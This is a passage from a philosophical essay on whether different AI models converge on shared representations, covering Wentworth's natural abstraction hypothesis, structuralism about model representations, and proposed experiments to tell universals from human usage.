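The related natural abstraction hypothesis holds that the world contains many summaries that are useful to anyone who wants to predict it, and that very different minds will arrive at them. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, developed it from the observation that some physical systems have such summaries. For a gas in a container, the energy, volume and number of particles contain nearly all the usable information about its behaviour a short time later.

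Wentworth's mathematical version concerns natural latents, hidden variables that meet two conditions. Suppose someone rolls a loaded die a thousand times. The die's bias accounts for everything the first 500 rolls have in common with the last 500, so anyone who knows the bias learns nothing more about one half from the other. Either half is also enough to estimate the bias fairly well. When both conditions hold, observers with different models of the same data can translate the variable from one model to another.

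Critics accept the mathematics but doubt how much it covers. The theorem applies wherever natural latents exist, but it does not show that trees, money or honesty are natural latents. Even the gas example depends on a choice of scale, because predicting the gas over a billionth of a second would require knowing about individual molecules. Physicists use different theories at different scales, and the concepts of one do not always carry over to another.

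A defender can reply that choosing a scale means choosing a question, and that the facts about the gas then determine which summary answers it. This preserves the claim that some summaries are objectively better than others, but it weakens the prediction that all minds will converge, because different minds may ask different questions. Koepke and colleagues' results fit this weaker version: vision and language models represent broad categories similarly, where their tasks overlap, but differ on details such as a car's pose, which matter more for pictures than for captions.

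### Structuralism about representations

Structuralism is the view that different models share only the relations among their representations. If researchers train the same model twice, the direction that represents "cat" will usually differ between the two runs, but rotating one run's set of directions may align it with the other's. Ramidi and Scharp conclude that a direction carries information only through its relations to other directions.

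Relations alone can sometimes identify individual items. Ramidi and Scharp describe an experiment in which Schnaus and colleagues matched images with category names using only the similarities within a vision model and those within a language model. With ten categories, this method classified 51 per cent of images correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. It works only if the structure is irregular enough. If bridges are at −1 on a line, cats at 0 and violins at 1, swapping bridges and violins leaves the distances unchanged, so the distances cannot be used to tell the two apart.

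The structuralist also has to specify which relations models share. Shi and colleagues proved that, in a simple setting, two learners with different training objectives order all distances the same way, and so represent the same things as more alike, although one set of distances is a stretched version of the other. But in real vision and language models, this kind of stretching explained almost none of the difference, so those models also differ in which things they represent as more alike.

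Structuralism fits this evidence better than the view that all models contain the same features. But the evidence cannot show that models share only relations, because neighbour overlap and CKA detect only relations. Huh and colleagues mention one finding that favours shared features, in which single neurons in different vision models responded to the same patterns.

Structuralism doesn't avoid the problem of universals either, because realists and nominalists can still disagree about whether two models share a relation, such as *being nearer than*, or are only arranged alike.

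### Comparisons that could separate the explanations

Agreement between models could reflect universals, objective similarity among particular things, or common human usage. The last explanation is the easiest to test, because human usage should matter less when the data do not come from people. Ramidi and Scharp describe a study in which the chemical features of molecules predicted whether people called a molecule's smell "citrus" or "woody", with a score of about 0.7 to 0.8 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Here usage follows similarities that people did not create, although the human nose determines which of them matter. In another study, which used 92 pictures of objects, pairs of pictures that produced similar brain activity in humans tended to do so in macaques. Macaques have no words for the objects, so common usage is unlikely to explain this agreement, but the similarity between their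 eyes and ours might.

Ramidi and Scharp suggest several further comparisons. The table shows what each explanation would lead one to expect.

| Comparison | If objective similarity explains the agreement | If human usage explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained on different kinds of data from one simulated world | They agree and recover the factors built into the simulation | They agree less when the data contain no human descriptions |
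| Models trained on data from very different cultures | They agree about physical things despite differences in language | They differ where the cultures classify things differently |
| Human-based models and recordings from other species | They agree wherever the species encounter the same things | They agree less, even about things that both species encounter |

The simulation would be the most informative, because researchers would know the true factors and could vary the descriptions separately. They could train a language model on reports from imaginary speakers who have one word for red cubes and blue spheres and another for blue cubes and red spheres. If the model still grouped objects by colour and shape, as a vision model might, that would be evidence against the idea that human word use explains the agreement between today's vision and language models. If it grouped them by the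 speakers' words instead, human vocabulary would explain more of that agreement. Because people would have designed the simulation, even grouping by colour and shape would not show that every possible mind would find the same factors.

Metalinguistic nominalism is a theory of what talk about shared features means, so finding that human usage explains why models agree would not establish it.

None of these comparisons could show whether there are universals or only objective similarities, because realists and nominalists would expect the same results. The results could still help Armstrong's followers identify universals, or Lewis's followers identify natural properties, because a predicate that many different learners arrive at independently is a better candidate than "grue".
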